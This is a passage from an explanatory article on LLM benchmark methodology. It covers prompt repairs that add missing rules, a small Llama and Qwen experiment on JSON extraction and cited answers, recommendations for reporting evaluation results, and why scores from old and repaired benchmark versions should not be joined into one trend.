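Each case ran only once, so Llama's drop from 19 to 16 could easily be chance. Qwen's drop to 9 is too large for that. Commey wrote the tasks, prompts and checks himself. Larger or newer models may react differently. His checks for cited answers don't test whether the cited passage supports the claim, and some of the answers that failed may have been good except for a missing citation marker.

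Most of the baseline's extraction failures came from explanations or formatting marks around the JSON. The obvious repair is to add one sentence, only to the extraction tasks, asking for raw JSON alone. Commey didn't test that sentence by itself, but it would leave the prompts for cited answers unchanged and so couldn't harm those answers. It would also make the result easier to interpret, because when a five-sentence addition raises the score, you can't tell which sentence helped.

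General improvements to a prompt are a poor substitute for the missing rule. *Automatically Evolving Prompt Guidelines for Task-Specific Optimization* (2026) found that complete prompts beat incomplete ones by 10.9 to 95.3 points in mathematics, medicine and programming. Two programs that automatically improve prompts failed to close the gap because they had no way to recover what the user had left out.

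### What to publish

A reader can judge a repair only by comparing the prompt with the checks, so the report should give the full prompt (including the system prompt and any instruction files) and list every check. The exact test data can stay secret. For each added rule, the report should show the old and new wording.

A report on the repaired task should also give the scores with the rule withheld and with it stated, each split into solve rate and compliance rate. "The score rose from 41% to 55%" leaves out the 12 tasks that went from passing to failing, so the report should include the number of tasks that changed in each direction, the number of runs and a confidence interval. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* recommends publishing the differences between models' scores, with the standard errors of those differences, as well as each model's score.

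Finally, every score needs a version number for the tasks and the scorer. Commey suggests adding a hash, a short code computed from the files that changes if anyone edits a single character. Two teams can then compare hashes to confirm that they used the same prompts.

### Why old and new scores don't form one trend

Suppose a model scored 41% on a benchmark in January, the benchmark's author added the missing rules to the prompts in March, and a newer model scored 57% in June. A chart connecting the two scores would show 16 points of progress. If the January model scores 55% on the repaired tasks, only 2 of those points come from the newer model.

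A repair raises some models' scores more than others', so adding 14 points to every old score wouldn't correct the chart. The revision of SWE-Bench Pro, for example, raised the scores of Liu and colleagues' trained models more than those of the untrained ones.

Changing the scorer causes the same problem. *A Systematic Approach for Large Language Models Debugging* (2026) gives models' scores before and after repairs to a diagram-drawing benchmark. The repairs revised the reference answers, redesigned the grading, removed unreliable measures and added more judging models. The new scores may well be more accurate, but the difference between the old and new scores doesn't measure any change in the models.

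Commey's own results include a more striking example, in which the apparent effect of the improved prompt reversed between two versions of a test. In the earlier version, which had 20 extraction cases, Llama passed all of them with the baseline prompt and 90% with the improved one. The later version started from the same hand-written cases and added more. Llama passed none of its 30 cases with the baseline prompt and 28 of them with the improved one. The later scorer required the entire response to be valid JSON, while the earlier one may have accepted JSON surrounded by other text. Commey keeps the older results in a separate table.

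A repaired benchmark should therefore start a new series of scores. Its maintainers can compare older models fairly by rerunning them on the new version while they are still available. If a model has been withdrawn, its old score should stay on the old chart.
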